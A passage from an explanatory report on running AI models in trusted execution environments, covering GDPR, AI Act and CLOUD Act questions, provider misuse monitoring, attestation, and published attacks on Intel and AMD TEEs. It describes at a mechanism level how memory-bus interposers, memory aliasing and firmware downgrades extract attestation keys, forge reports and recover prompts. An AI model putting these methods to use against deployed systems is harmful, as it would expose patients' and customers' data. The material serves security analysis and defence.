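Machine unlearning is meant to remove a record's influence by adjusting the finished model instead of retraining it. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that no current method gives a practical guarantee of removal in models of this size, and that there is little consensus on how to apply the right to be forgotten to them. A test that fails to extract the patient's name is evidence that the unlearning worked, but it isn't proof.

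Where deleting personal information is technically difficult, Article 47 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires the organisation to stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures, which could mean switching off an AI assistant.

The hospital can avoid most of these problems by not training on identifiable records. The assistant could instead look up a patient's file when an authorised doctor asks about that patient. Erasing the file from the database would then be enough, and the ordinary access rules would govern who sees it.

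### Accuracy, bias, logs and human oversight

Isolation does not change the quality of a model's answers. Li and colleagues' model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 54.8% of cases, up from 48.6% before fine-tuning, and it would make the same mistakes inside a TEE. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so a patient can demand that a wrong diagnosis in their file be corrected.

The AI Act adds further duties if the assistant is high-risk, which it would be if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. Those duties would apply from August 2028. Under Article 10, the training data must be sufficiently representative, and the developer must examine it for bias. If the training records under-represent young women, the assistant may miss their illnesses more often. Attestation would not reveal this, because it only confirms that the model is the approved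 one. The hospital can find the problem by comparing error rates across patient groups, before launch and regularly afterwards.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and hospitals that use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The article does not require full transcripts, but the logs must help identify risks and support monitoring. An attestation report cannot replace these logs because it identifies the software but does not record what the assistant told a doctor. A TEE that discards everything after each session would leave the hospital with nothing to examine. The program inside the TEE should encrypt its logs with a key that the hospital controls and store them outside the TEE.

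Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system, which includes interpreting its output, recognising their own tendency to over-rely on it, and overriding it. Hardware isolation cannot establish that a tired doctor considered the system's suggestion before accepting it. Effective oversight takes training, enough time per case, and a screen that shows the evidence for and against a diagnosis.

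### Misuse that the provider cannot see

The hospital can read its logs with its own key, but the cloud operator and the model's developer cannot, which conflicts with the developer's own duties and policies. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after launch and report serious incidents. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also track and report such incidents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its voluntary commitments that it regularly updates how it detects misuse based on how people use its models. Developers usually detect misuse by storing conversations, scanning them automatically and having staff read the suspicious ones.

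Services that deny the provider access to user data mostly move the scanning into the protected environment. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promises that no employee can access user data even in an emergency, and that the system discards the data when the session ends. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, describes "AI Safety Modules" that run in TEEs and check each reply against Google's policies before the user receives it. If a server crashes, Google removes user data from the diagnostic files as far as possible and requires more than one person to approve access to them.

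Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, deletes each request after answering it. Apple says only pre-specified logs and metrics can leave the servers, so engineers get some information about faults but cannot see the conversations that led to them.

Meta designed its system to let the company see even less. Models in its TEEs may classify what users write, but the system is designed to hide from Meta both the results and the amount of traffic to those models, which might reveal the results. WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, launched in May 2026, uses this system and stores no log of conversations on servers, according to Tech Times' *Meta Launches Incognito AI Chat Days After Removing Instagram Encryption* (2026).

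A check inside the TEE can block a dangerous answer, but the provider loses most of the records it would need afterwards. If the AI gives harmful medical advice, the provider has no log to support a complaint or a safety review. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, supports keeping such chats private but points out that users are placing great trust in the AI not to mislead them. Social Media Today's *Meta adds incognito AI chats to WhatsApp* also raises the question of who would notice that the advice was wrong.

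Checking messages one at a time also misses patterns across them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a provider has to store data long enough to compare those sessions. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with its Fable 5 model for this reason. At the hospital, for example, someone with several stolen logins could use each one to request a few patients' details. Each request would look normal, and the theft would be visible only when the requests were compared.

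Many of Anthropic's regulated customers objected to the retention. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which does not rely on a TEE. Customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read them. This would suit a hospital, whose employees already have permission to see patient data, but the customer now has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The customer also has to trust Anthropic's systems, which still process the data. Because not all AI chips fully support confidential computing yet, Anthropic has separately explored a design in which a small, secure program loads and runs the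 model. This program can run in a trusted environment.

A provider can keep some records without keeping everything. Tinfoil, which runs AI models in TEEs, says in its *Security and Privacy FAQ* that its chat service retains violation flags and conversation IDs for enforcement, but not the conversation content from its safety checks. It can therefore act against repeat offenders, but would have little evidence to review if one appealed. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private computing team, argues that these technologies can improve both safety and privacy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

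MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests requiring every run of a model to pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logging, so that nobody has to monitor users' chats. This could prevent much misuse, but someone would have to open the audit log to investigate the rest. A hospital is an obvious choice to do this for its own AI assistant, but a consumer chatbot has no comparable institution between the company and the user.

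### Is isolation only a security measure?

Advocates of isolation can reply that it was only meant to provide security, and that no security product obtains consent or corrects a diagnosis. They can point to their more careful statements, such as the acknowledgement in Canonical's article that the GDPR does not mandate confidential computing by name. The ICO tells organisations not to assume that a TEE is a complete solution even for security. If vendors claimed no more than this, the hospital's other legal problems would not be an argument against isolation.

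Some vendors claim more. Edgeless Systems' *GDPR compliance* says "Fulfill GDPR requirements easily" and that the company's products help ensure compliance "holistically". NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* says regulated industries' workloads will meet "data residency, compliance, and governance requirements". Yet the reading list in NVIDIA's article on performance includes only two legal provisions, the HIPAA Security Rule and Article 32 of the GDPR, and both concern security. HIPAA also has a separate Privacy Rule, which limits how a US hospital may use and disclose patient records.

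The Confidential Computing Consortium's GDPR paper says that organisations can train AI models on sensitive data in TEEs "while maintaining GDPR compliance". Its section on Article 5 lists lawfulness, fairness, accuracy and storage limits among the principles, but explains only how isolation helps with integrity and confidentiality. The paper does not discuss the articles on legal basis, health data, erasure or automated decisions, so the hospital could follow all of its advice and still have trained its assistant unlawfully.

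Anjuna's *How Confidential Computing Closes the Compliance Gap in Regulated Industries* reports that 68% of surveyed adopters named better regulatory compliance as a benefit. The figure comes from a white paper that the consortium sponsored, and it measures what customers believe, not whether they comply. The ICO makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. It says TEEs can help with security and provide evidence of the steps an organisation took to reduce risks.

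## Foreign access, data location and the chip maker's keys

An EU hospital that rents GPUs may send its patients' data to a data centre abroad, in which case the GDPR's rules on transfers apply. Even if the data stays in Europe, a foreign company may own the data centre, and that company's government may be able to order it to hand the data over. Isolation appeals to customers with either concern, and the Confidential Computing Consortium notes in its 2026 framework that cloud providers now present confidential virtual machines as support for "sovereign controls".

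### When a foreign cloud needs readable data

The simplest way to transfer personal data abroad legally is under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. Without one, exporters commonly use standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms that the Commission drafted. Because a contract can't bind a foreign government, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schrems II* in July 2020 that exporters must check whether the destination's laws undermine the contract. If they do, the exporter has to add "supplementary measures" that fix the specific weakness, or not transfer the data.

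In July 2023 the European Commission adopted an adequacy decision for American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. The decision lets a hospital send data to these companies without supplementary measures. But the Court of Justice struck down both of the framework's predecessors, so the hospital has reason to know what it would need if the court struck down this one too.

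The European Data Protection Board has described what would count. In *Recommendations 01/2020*, the EDPB (2021) assesses seven use cases in which foreign authorities have excessive powers of access. Three of them bear on isolation:

- **Encrypted backup.** Encryption is an effective measure if the exporter, or someone it trusts in a jurisdiction with equivalent protection, is the only one to hold the keys.
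- **Split processing.** Several independent companies in different countries each process a piece that reveals nothing by itself, for example with secure multiparty computation. This is effective if nothing suggests that the countries' authorities are working together.
- **Cloud processing of readable data.** The board is "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure", given the state of the art.

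Running a language model on a rented GPU would normally fall under the last of these. The board does not rule out that future technology could achieve the same purpose "without requiring access in the clear".

Supporters of isolation can argue that this technology now exists. The board's negative finding applies where the provider needs readable data to do its job, but in a TEE only the customer's program reads the data. The customer can also keep its key broker in Europe and release keys only after attestation. None of the seven use cases involves a TEE, so the board has not rejected this argument.

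The argument would still be hard to win. The EDPB expects foreign authorities either to demand data from the company or to enter "the processing facilities themselves". A government inside the data centre is a physical attacker, and according to ANSSI, the chip makers' designs do not aim to stop physical attackers. For encrypted backups, the board requires encryption that can withstand the authorities' resources and runs on software without known vulnerabilities, with keys controlled by the exporter or someone it trusts. In a TEE, the keys that encrypt memory are in a chip in the provider's building, and researchers keep finding new vulnerabilities. A hospital that relied on isolation alone would have to persuade its regulator to accept these weaknesses, and the regulator can order it to stop the transfer.

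### Whether ciphertext is personal data for the operator

Another argument is that an operator that sees only ciphertext may never receive personal data, so the transfer rules would not apply at all. The Court of Justice's ruling of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* gives this some support.

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. Several of them complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), explains that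 coded data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the coding prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data is not personal for that recipient.

The full judgment, available on the legal database Lexploria, attaches two conditions. The recipient must be unable to undo the protection during any processing it controls. The protection must also prevent the recipient from identifying people in other ways, such as by cross-checking the data against other sources. The Court disregards a means of identification if the law forbids it or it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

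Like Deloitte, the operator of a TEE holds coded data without the key. But the operator also controls the machine that decrypts the data, whereas Deloitte had no control over the SRB's records. The vendors and ANSSI disagree about whether the operator could undo the protection. The Court also held that coded data is personal when it passes to someone with reasonable means of identifying people. A government that could break the TEE, or obtain the keys elsewhere, might be such a recipient.

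A more direct obstacle is that cloud providers usually act as processors, meaning they handle data on a customer's instructions. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) accept that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, but treat processors differently. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that data that is personal for the customer is also personal for the processor, even if the processor could not identify anyone. The Austrian law firm E+H gives the example of a retailer that sends coded customer records to an analytics company. If the retailer can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the analytics company too. A hospital can identify its own patients, so on this view its cloud provider is processing personal data with or without a TEE.

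The board adopted these guidelines on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation. A GDPR amendment that the Commission proposed in November 2025 could have helped the vendors more. Under it, information would not be personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the member states' compromise text in the Council deleted the proposal on 21 May 2026. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation*, a law firm commentary published after the draft guidelines, describes the proposal's fate as still uncertain.

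### The CLOUD Act and the provider with nothing to disclose

In 2016, a US federal appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give investigators data it stored in Ireland. Congress reversed that result in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data. The act therefore covers data in an American company's Frankfurt data centre, and it may also cover data held by a European company that does enough business in the US.

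The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) defends the CLOUD Act as a clarification of existing law. Investigators who want the contents of an account still need a warrant from an independent judge, who must find probable cause that the account contains evidence of a specific crime. The act does not permit bulk collection. The department says many other countries, including France and Ireland, claim similar powers over data abroad. This is the government's own account, but it suggests that a hospital has less to fear from the CLOUD Act than from intelligence collection, which follows other rules.

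Vendors can make a neat argument about such warrants:

1. A warrant applies only to what the provider possesses or controls.
2. With a TEE, the provider possesses ciphertext, while the customer or its key broker holds the keys.
3. The act creates no new power to make providers decrypt data, as a legal commentary on JD Supra confirms.
4. The provider can therefore comply in full by handing over ciphertext.

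Running an AI workload in a trusted execution environment (TEE), with the customer holding the log encryption key, protects data reasonably well against a routine criminal warrant served on the cloud provider. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant runs in a TEE, encrypts its logs with the hospital's key and stores nothing else. An investigator who served the provider with a warrant a month later would get an encrypted disk and would have to go to the hospital for readable logs.

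The argument fails if the provider holds the keys, and ANSSI notes that cloud customers often use their provider's key management service. The provider also keeps records that no TEE protects, such as billing details and connection times, and the act covers "any record or other information pertaining to a customer".

A harder objection is that the provider can't read the data partly because it chooses not to attack the TEE. It controls the hypervisor and the building, and it could mount an attack if it wanted to or had to. The commentary on JD Supra points out that the CLOUD Act doesn't stop providers from decrypting data voluntarily. Intelligence law may go further. In 2021 the EDPB cited section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which American companies had to hand over data in their possession, and wrote that this duty "may extend to any cryptographic keys". At the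 time, the section also let the government demand a company's technical assistance. A European hospital can't settle by contract whether that assistance could include attacking its TEE, because that is a question for American courts.

Isolation therefore limits what a provider can hand over in response to an ordinary order, but the provider is still subject to the order, and French policy starts from that fact.

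### What SecNumCloud demands

SecNumCloud is the qualification that ANSSI gives to cloud providers it considers trustworthy. French government policy requires state bodies with particularly sensitive data to choose protected cloud services, according to the discussion of SecNumCloud in Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The current requirements are in version 3.2 of ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022). Section 19.2 requires providers to store and process customers' data in the EU and to administer the service from there. Section 19.6 deals with foreign law.

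ANSSI says this is the section that confidential computing cannot meet on its own. It does not go through the section clause by clause, but the wording makes the reason fairly clear.

| What section 19.6 demands | Does isolation help? |
|---|---|
| The provider has its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU | No |
| Non-EU companies own at most 24% of the provider each and 39% together, and have no veto or power to appoint most of its board | No |
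| Non-EU suppliers have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, or technical data about customers such as logs, directories and access settings | Partly, because a TEE can hide the workload but not records kept outside it |
| The provider can keep the service running by itself or with a choice of at least two other companies, unless the supplier is itself qualified | No, and reliance on a chip maker's verification service could make this harder |
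| The provider tells customers within a month about changes that affect compliance | No |

Most of these demands concern who owns the provider and who can give it orders. Even a perfect TEE would not change the fact that a provider is American. The demand for autonomy also raises a problem that vendors rarely discuss. If a key broker releases keys only after Intel's or NVIDIA's online service approves the attestation, an interruption to that service could prevent workloads from starting. A provider would need its own verifier to avoid this.

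ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, called the ownership limits protectionist and noted that only four companies, all French, had obtained the qualification since 2016. CNIL, France's data protection authority, supports such limits. Its *Cloud* (2024) warned that hosts with American parent companies may have to disclose data to US authorities, and asked the EU to restore similar guarantees in the draft European certification for cloud services. ITIF's figure shows that the rules restricted competition. However, a TEE could replace the ownership limits only if it could protect data from the company that runs it, and ANSSI does not believe that current TEEs can.

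### Why attestation does not show where a machine is

Rules like section 19.2 require data to stay in a particular place. An attestation report can't prove this on its own, because it contains no location and the same chip would sign the same report anywhere.

This omission also weakens security. The chip makers assume that nobody tampers with the hardware, which is more plausible in a guarded data centre than elsewhere. Tampering has become cheap, and *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks on the memory bus that use equipment costing less than $1,000. Some of these attacks let the attacker take the keys that sign attestations. A company could tell its users that its AI service runs in a well-known cloud, run it on a machine in its own office, and still send them valid attestations.

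Rezabek and colleagues propose to combine the chip's report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a security component that records measurements of each program as a computer starts and signs the record with its own key. In their design, the cloud provider issues the certificate for that key, so a valid signature links the machine to the provider. They built the system on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. In the simpler version, where Google manages the host and gives each virtual machine a software TPM, a check works like this:

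1. The user sends a request to the confidential virtual machine for evidence from both sources.
2. The software TPM signs its record of how the virtual machine started.
3. The TDX hardware produces its own report, which includes measurements of the same start-up.
4. The user, or a program inside the virtual machine, checks both signatures and compares the two sets of measurements.

The comparison is necessary because a dishonest operator could run the virtual machine in its own office and forward the TPM request to a genuine Google server. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match attack. A simple forwarding attempt fails because the Google server has started different software, so the measurements do not match.

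A more careful attacker could start identical software on both machines. The second version of the design deals with this by linking the two reports with a key. It is meant for a rented bare-metal server, where the customer installs the host software and users have no reason to trust that software. The server's physical TPM unlocks the software TPM's signing key only if the host has started the approved software. The virtual machine then puts a hash of the matching public key in its TDX report. A TPM on another server has a different key, which does not match that hash.

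The method is useful when a company rents machines from a cloud and its users distrust the company more than the cloud, but it offers much less to a customer who distrusts the cloud. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the provider will not physically attack its own servers, because the damage to its reputation would exceed any gain. This assumption is plausible for an attack on an ordinary customer, but a provider under a secret government order has different incentives.

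The proof also identifies the provider more directly than it identifies the country. To show that a server is in the EU, the provider would have to certify each TPM's location and replace the certificate whenever it moved the server. A signed statement of location is better evidence than an unsigned one, but the regulator would still be relying on the provider's word. AMD's SEV-SNP can't yet support the design because it doesn't measure software that loads after launch. An AI service would also have to tie its GPUs to the same proof.

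### A state that can compel the chip maker

These attestations depend on the root keys of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which are all American companies. ANSSI notes that their designs are not meant to resist a state that can coerce the manufacturer, and Rezabek and colleagues also exclude such a state from their threat model.

A state could use its power over a manufacturer as follows:

1. It orders the manufacturer to certify a signing key that belongs to a piece of software and not to a chip.
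2. The cloud operator starts the customer's program in an ordinary virtual machine, where it can read everything.
3. The software signs a false report, which states that the program is running in a TEE with the latest firmware.
4. The customer's key broker finds a valid chain of certificates and the expected measurement, and releases the key.

The state could also have the manufacturer sign a firmware update with a deliberate flaw. If either method were discovered, the diplomatic and commercial damage would be serious, because customers everywhere would stop trusting the manufacturer's chips. ANSSI cites no case of a state doing this. The danger matters to a defence ministry but is remote for most hospitals.

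The false report is useful only to someone who has the operator's help or access to its machines. ANSSI similarly writes that customers need not trust the cloud provider, "assuming it does not collude with the Manufacturer". Many European customers rent American chips from American clouds, so the US government has authority over both the chip maker and the cloud provider. Moving to a European provider puts the two companies under different governments. If that provider also certified its own TPMs, as Rezabek and colleagues suggest, a false Intel signature alone would no longer deceive a verifier, although a flaw in the chip itself still could.

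SecNumCloud does not remove this dependence. Section 19.6 limits foreign ownership of the provider and foreign suppliers' access to data, but it does not require European processors, so a French provider can satisfy the ownership rules and still run every workload on chips whose root keys are in the US. The Confidential Computing Consortium advises company boards to review their dependence on a few vendors. They will find few alternatives, because a chip from another country would only move the dependence there.

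### China's questions to NVIDIA and American location checks

China has raised the same concern with NVIDIA directly. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over the H20, a Hopper-generation GPU that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator asked NVIDIA to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors in the chip and provide supporting documents. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

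NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors, and a few days later its chief security officer argued that they should never have kill switches either, because hackers would exploit them. Buyers can't easily check the denial about backdoors, because much of the chips' design is unpublished. Gu and colleagues found no backdoor in the H100, but their methods could not rule one out.

The American proposals that worried China address chip smuggling. Export controls restrict which countries may buy advanced AI chips, and officials want to know whether chips sold to one country end up in another. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require that such chips have location verification before companies export them. As introduced, the bill gave the department 180 days after enactment to impose this rule and required exporters to report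 diverted chips. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips.

A location check can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if *t* is the round trip in milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometres is

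*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t*

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The check fails, however, if someone has extracted the signing key and can answer from a computer near the server.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built software of this kind, which customers can choose to install and which uses the GPU's confidential computing features. The precision suits export control, where it may be enough to know that a chip is not in China, but it is less suited to European rules on data location. A circle of 1,000 kilometres around Frankfurt includes London and Zurich, both outside the EU, so a hospital would need a much shorter delay or several servers in different cities, or would have to trust what the provider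 says.

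## Whether isolation withstands the machine's operator

Location checks, like every other use of attestation, fail once someone can sign reports with a stolen key. Since late 2024, researchers have shown several ways to steal these keys, and other ways to read or alter a TEE's data without a key. Some of these attacks require opening the server and handling its memory modules, while others need only an administrator's ordinary control of the host software.

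### What encrypted memory still reveals

A confidential virtual machine's data leaves the processor only as ciphertext, so a device wired between the processor and the memory should learn nothing from it. On current servers it can learn something, because the encryption is deterministic. If *E* is the encryption method, *K* the key, *a* the address and *p* the data, the memory stores

*c* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *p*)

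and nothing on the right-hand side changes from one write to the next unless the data does. If the same ciphertext appears twice at one address, the data was the same both times.

Such repetitions can reveal a secret signing key. To sign a message, a program processes a secret number a few bits at a time, and at each step it fetches one of a small set of precomputed values. An observer who can tell these values apart by their ciphertexts can reconstruct the secret number and calculate the key from it.

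The processor also can't tell whether the memory has returned the latest data or an old copy. SEV-SNP's ownership table stops a hostile hypervisor from swapping pages, but it doesn't check what a memory module sends back. The original SGX for PCs had stronger encryption and protection against replayed data. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that manufacturers dropped both from server processors so that protected memory could grow from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Large AI workloads need that capacity.

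### Attacks through the memory modules

BadRAM, an attack from December 2024, affected AMD's third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors. A memory module reports its size to the computer at start-up. If it overstates the size, two addresses can lead to the same physical location, and an attacker can use one address to get around the protection on the other. According to the slides for *BadRAM* (2025), the attack costs about $10, requires access to the module only once, and breaks SEV-SNP's attestation. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* warns that privileged software can do the same without that access if the module does not lock its size data.

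AMD released firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at start-up, and SecurityWeek reports that the researchers confirmed the fix. Intel's TDX already had a similar check.

In September 2025, researchers from the same team got around start-up checks with an attack called Battering RAM. They built a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory and can create duplicate addresses after the server has started. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where several of them work, put its cost at under 50 euros. The attack works on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. On Intel machines it let the researchers read and write SGX's protected memory at will, and on AMD machines it can compromise the confidentiality and integrity of SEV-SNP.

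AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announces no fix, because the attack is outside the published threat model. Intel took the same position, but pointed to an optional integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that adds protection against duplicate addresses. Intel's statement also covers WireTap, a related attack that only reads DDR4 memory traffic and can expose SGX attestation keys.

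In October 2025, TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker must also control the host's operating system. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

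Researchers extracted the key that certifies an Intel server's attestations, even though Intel's own service rated the server as fully up to date. They needed to observe only one signing operation. SGX and TDX both rely on this key, so extracting it broke both.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's Zen 5 processors, whose ciphertext hiding feature prevents the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a protected machine's memory. The feature has no effect on a device attached to the memory itself. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, as it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. These were the application's keys, not AMD's attestation key, so the result is less far-reaching than the one on Intel.

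Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise states that AMD plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no update to microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions, can change the memory encryption on existing processors. The weakness will therefore remain as long as the current servers are in use.

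A lasting fix would require new hardware. The *BadRAM* slides list stronger encryption as one option but add that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned it. The other option is to put the memory in the same package as the processor, as NVIDIA does with the H100, but this limits how much memory a machine can have.

### How one stolen key creates many false machines

With the stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report about any software on any computer, even one without a TEE. They tried this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running packaged applications in TDX. Two dstack applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

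TEE.fail showed that an attacker can present a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, without breaking the GPU. Gu and colleagues had concluded from the H100's design that a compromised virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection, and this attack is a practical example.

Every chip has its own key, so stealing one doesn't let a thief decrypt the memory of other machines. But a stolen key can still do wider damage, because a verifier usually accepts any genuine chip with recent firmware, since a cloud customer doesn't know in advance which server it will get. Suppose a hospital's key broker releases the decryption key for its AI model to any up-to-date TDX machine that reports the expected software. An attacker could buy one server, extract the chip's key at home, and use it to sign reports for any number of ordinary computers. The cloud's machines would be as safe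 as before, but the hospital couldn't tell them from the attacker's by their reports.

A break-in does more damage when many machines share a secret. Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of $57 million, keeps the same master key in an enclave on every participating machine. Chuang and colleagues broke into the enclave on a single machine, which was enough to obtain the key and expose the whole network's private data.

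### Revocation and its limits

A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key by putting its certificate on a published list. Verifiers that consult the list then reject every report signed with that key. This works well once the manufacturer knows of the theft, but KU Leuven says that Battering RAM can be carried out without leaving a trace. A thief whose key is revoked can also take another from a second server. If a whole generation of chips has an unfixable weakness, revoking every key would shut out the honest customers who rent those chips.

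Customers can instead accept only specific chips that they know are in a secure place. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to use lists of such chips or proofs of location, including the Proof of Cloud approach that Rezabek and colleagues describe. A list keeps out a stranger with a stolen key, but it doesn't protect customers from the cloud operator, whose own chips are on the list.

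### How updates replace keys

Most software attacks exploit a bug that the manufacturer can fix. But an attacker who stole a key before the update could go on signing reports with it, so the update has to change the key as well. AMD does this with a chain of hashes. Each chip has a secret root seed, and in simplified form

*s*₂₅₅ = root seed, *s*ᵢ₋₁ = Hash(*s*ᵢ)

Firmware with security version *v* receives a secret, *s*ᵥ, from which the chip derives the key that signs its reports. Version 10 can calculate *s*₉ by hashing *s*₁₀, but it cannot calculate *s*₁₁, because that would require reversing the hash. An attacker who exploits a bug in version 10 can forge reports for version 10 and earlier, but not for version 11. When AMD fixes the bug, it raises the version number, and customers set their verifiers to reject reports from older versions.

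The fix protects a customer only if the customer's verifier rejects old versions. The sample policy in NIST's diabetes example did not require an up-to-date machine. For BadRAM, the verifier must also check a separate bit in the attestation report, which confirms that the search for duplicate addresses has finished and found none.

### The root seed of AMD's Milan processors

The chain protects newer keys only as long as the root seed stays secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. An operator can replace this firmware remotely through the server's management controller.

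Shen and Qin combined two weaknesses. The first, which they call MilanLaunchy, let them run their own code on the chip's security processor by going back to an old firmware version with a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. That alone would have given them only the old version's keys. The second, BadFuse, concerns the fuses that store the chip's seed. Software cannot read these fuses but can write to them, and this gave them two independent ways to work out the seed. With the seed, they could forge a valid report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released.

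Other researchers had obtained the same kind of seed in 2021 by disturbing the processor's voltage, which requires physical access. Shen and Qin's attack works without physical access, so chip makers can't dismiss it as a physical attack.

AMD responded to BadFuse by saying that no action was necessary, because the attacker first needs MilanLaunchy, which relies on an already disclosed vulnerability. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls this a legacy attack and says that firmware from 2021 onwards prevents it. That is true only while the modern firmware stays installed, and a hostile operator can reinstall the old firmware because Milan has no mechanism to stop this. The version number in the attestation report would normally expose the downgrade, but an operator with the root seed can sign a report with any version number.

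Because no update can give a Milan chip a new seed, a customer who distrusts the machine's operator should refuse Milan processors, even if their reports show recent firmware. Shen and Qin demonstrated the complete attack only on Milan. AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also verify the decrypted firmware, which blocks the method MilanLaunchy used.

### StackWarp and other flaws that updates can fix

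StackWarp is also a software attack, but AMD has fixed the flaw it exploits. Modern processor cores can run two programs at once, so a hostile operator can run its own code on the same core as a confidential virtual machine. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found an undocumented setting that the operator can change from its half of the core to alter the stack pointer in the protected half. The stack pointer holds the address of a program's current working data, which includes the location where the program continues after it finishes a function.

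The attack let researchers recover a private encryption key, log in to a protected machine without the password, and gain administrator privileges inside it in two ways. It worked on Zen 5 processors that were fully patched at the time.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw's severity at 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 4.6 on a newer one. These scores seem low for an attack that can bypass a password. They partly reflect that the attacker needs administrator privileges on the host, which are hard for an outsider to get but which the operator already has.

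AMD supplied a microcode fix to server makers in July 2025, which gave cloud providers about six months to install it before AMD published the flaw in January 2026. For most of the affected server processors, AMD lists the lowest microcode version that a verifier should accept, so a customer can check that the operator has installed the fix. Google researchers found another flaw that could let an attacker load malicious microcode. AMD rated that flaw as high severity and then arranged similar checks.

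These fixes show that the update system works, but customers have needed it often. Shen and Qin list more than half a dozen other software attacks on SEV-SNP since 2024. For each, there was a period when the operator could have attacked a customer whose verifier accepted the machine as up to date. This record supports ANSSI's expectation that more attacks will follow.

### Recovering prompts without reading memory

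Some attacks can recover a prompt without decrypting anything. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's number in a table, where every entry has its own location in memory. An operator that can find out which locations the program uses, and in what order, can reconstruct the prompt.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on confidential virtual machines that use Intel TDX. The host still shares the processor's caches with the protected machine and manages its memory, and both indirectly reveal which memory it is using. The attacker needs control of the host software but no physical access and no help from inside the virtual machine. The attacker must also know the model's vocabulary, which is usually public because companies tend to build on public models.

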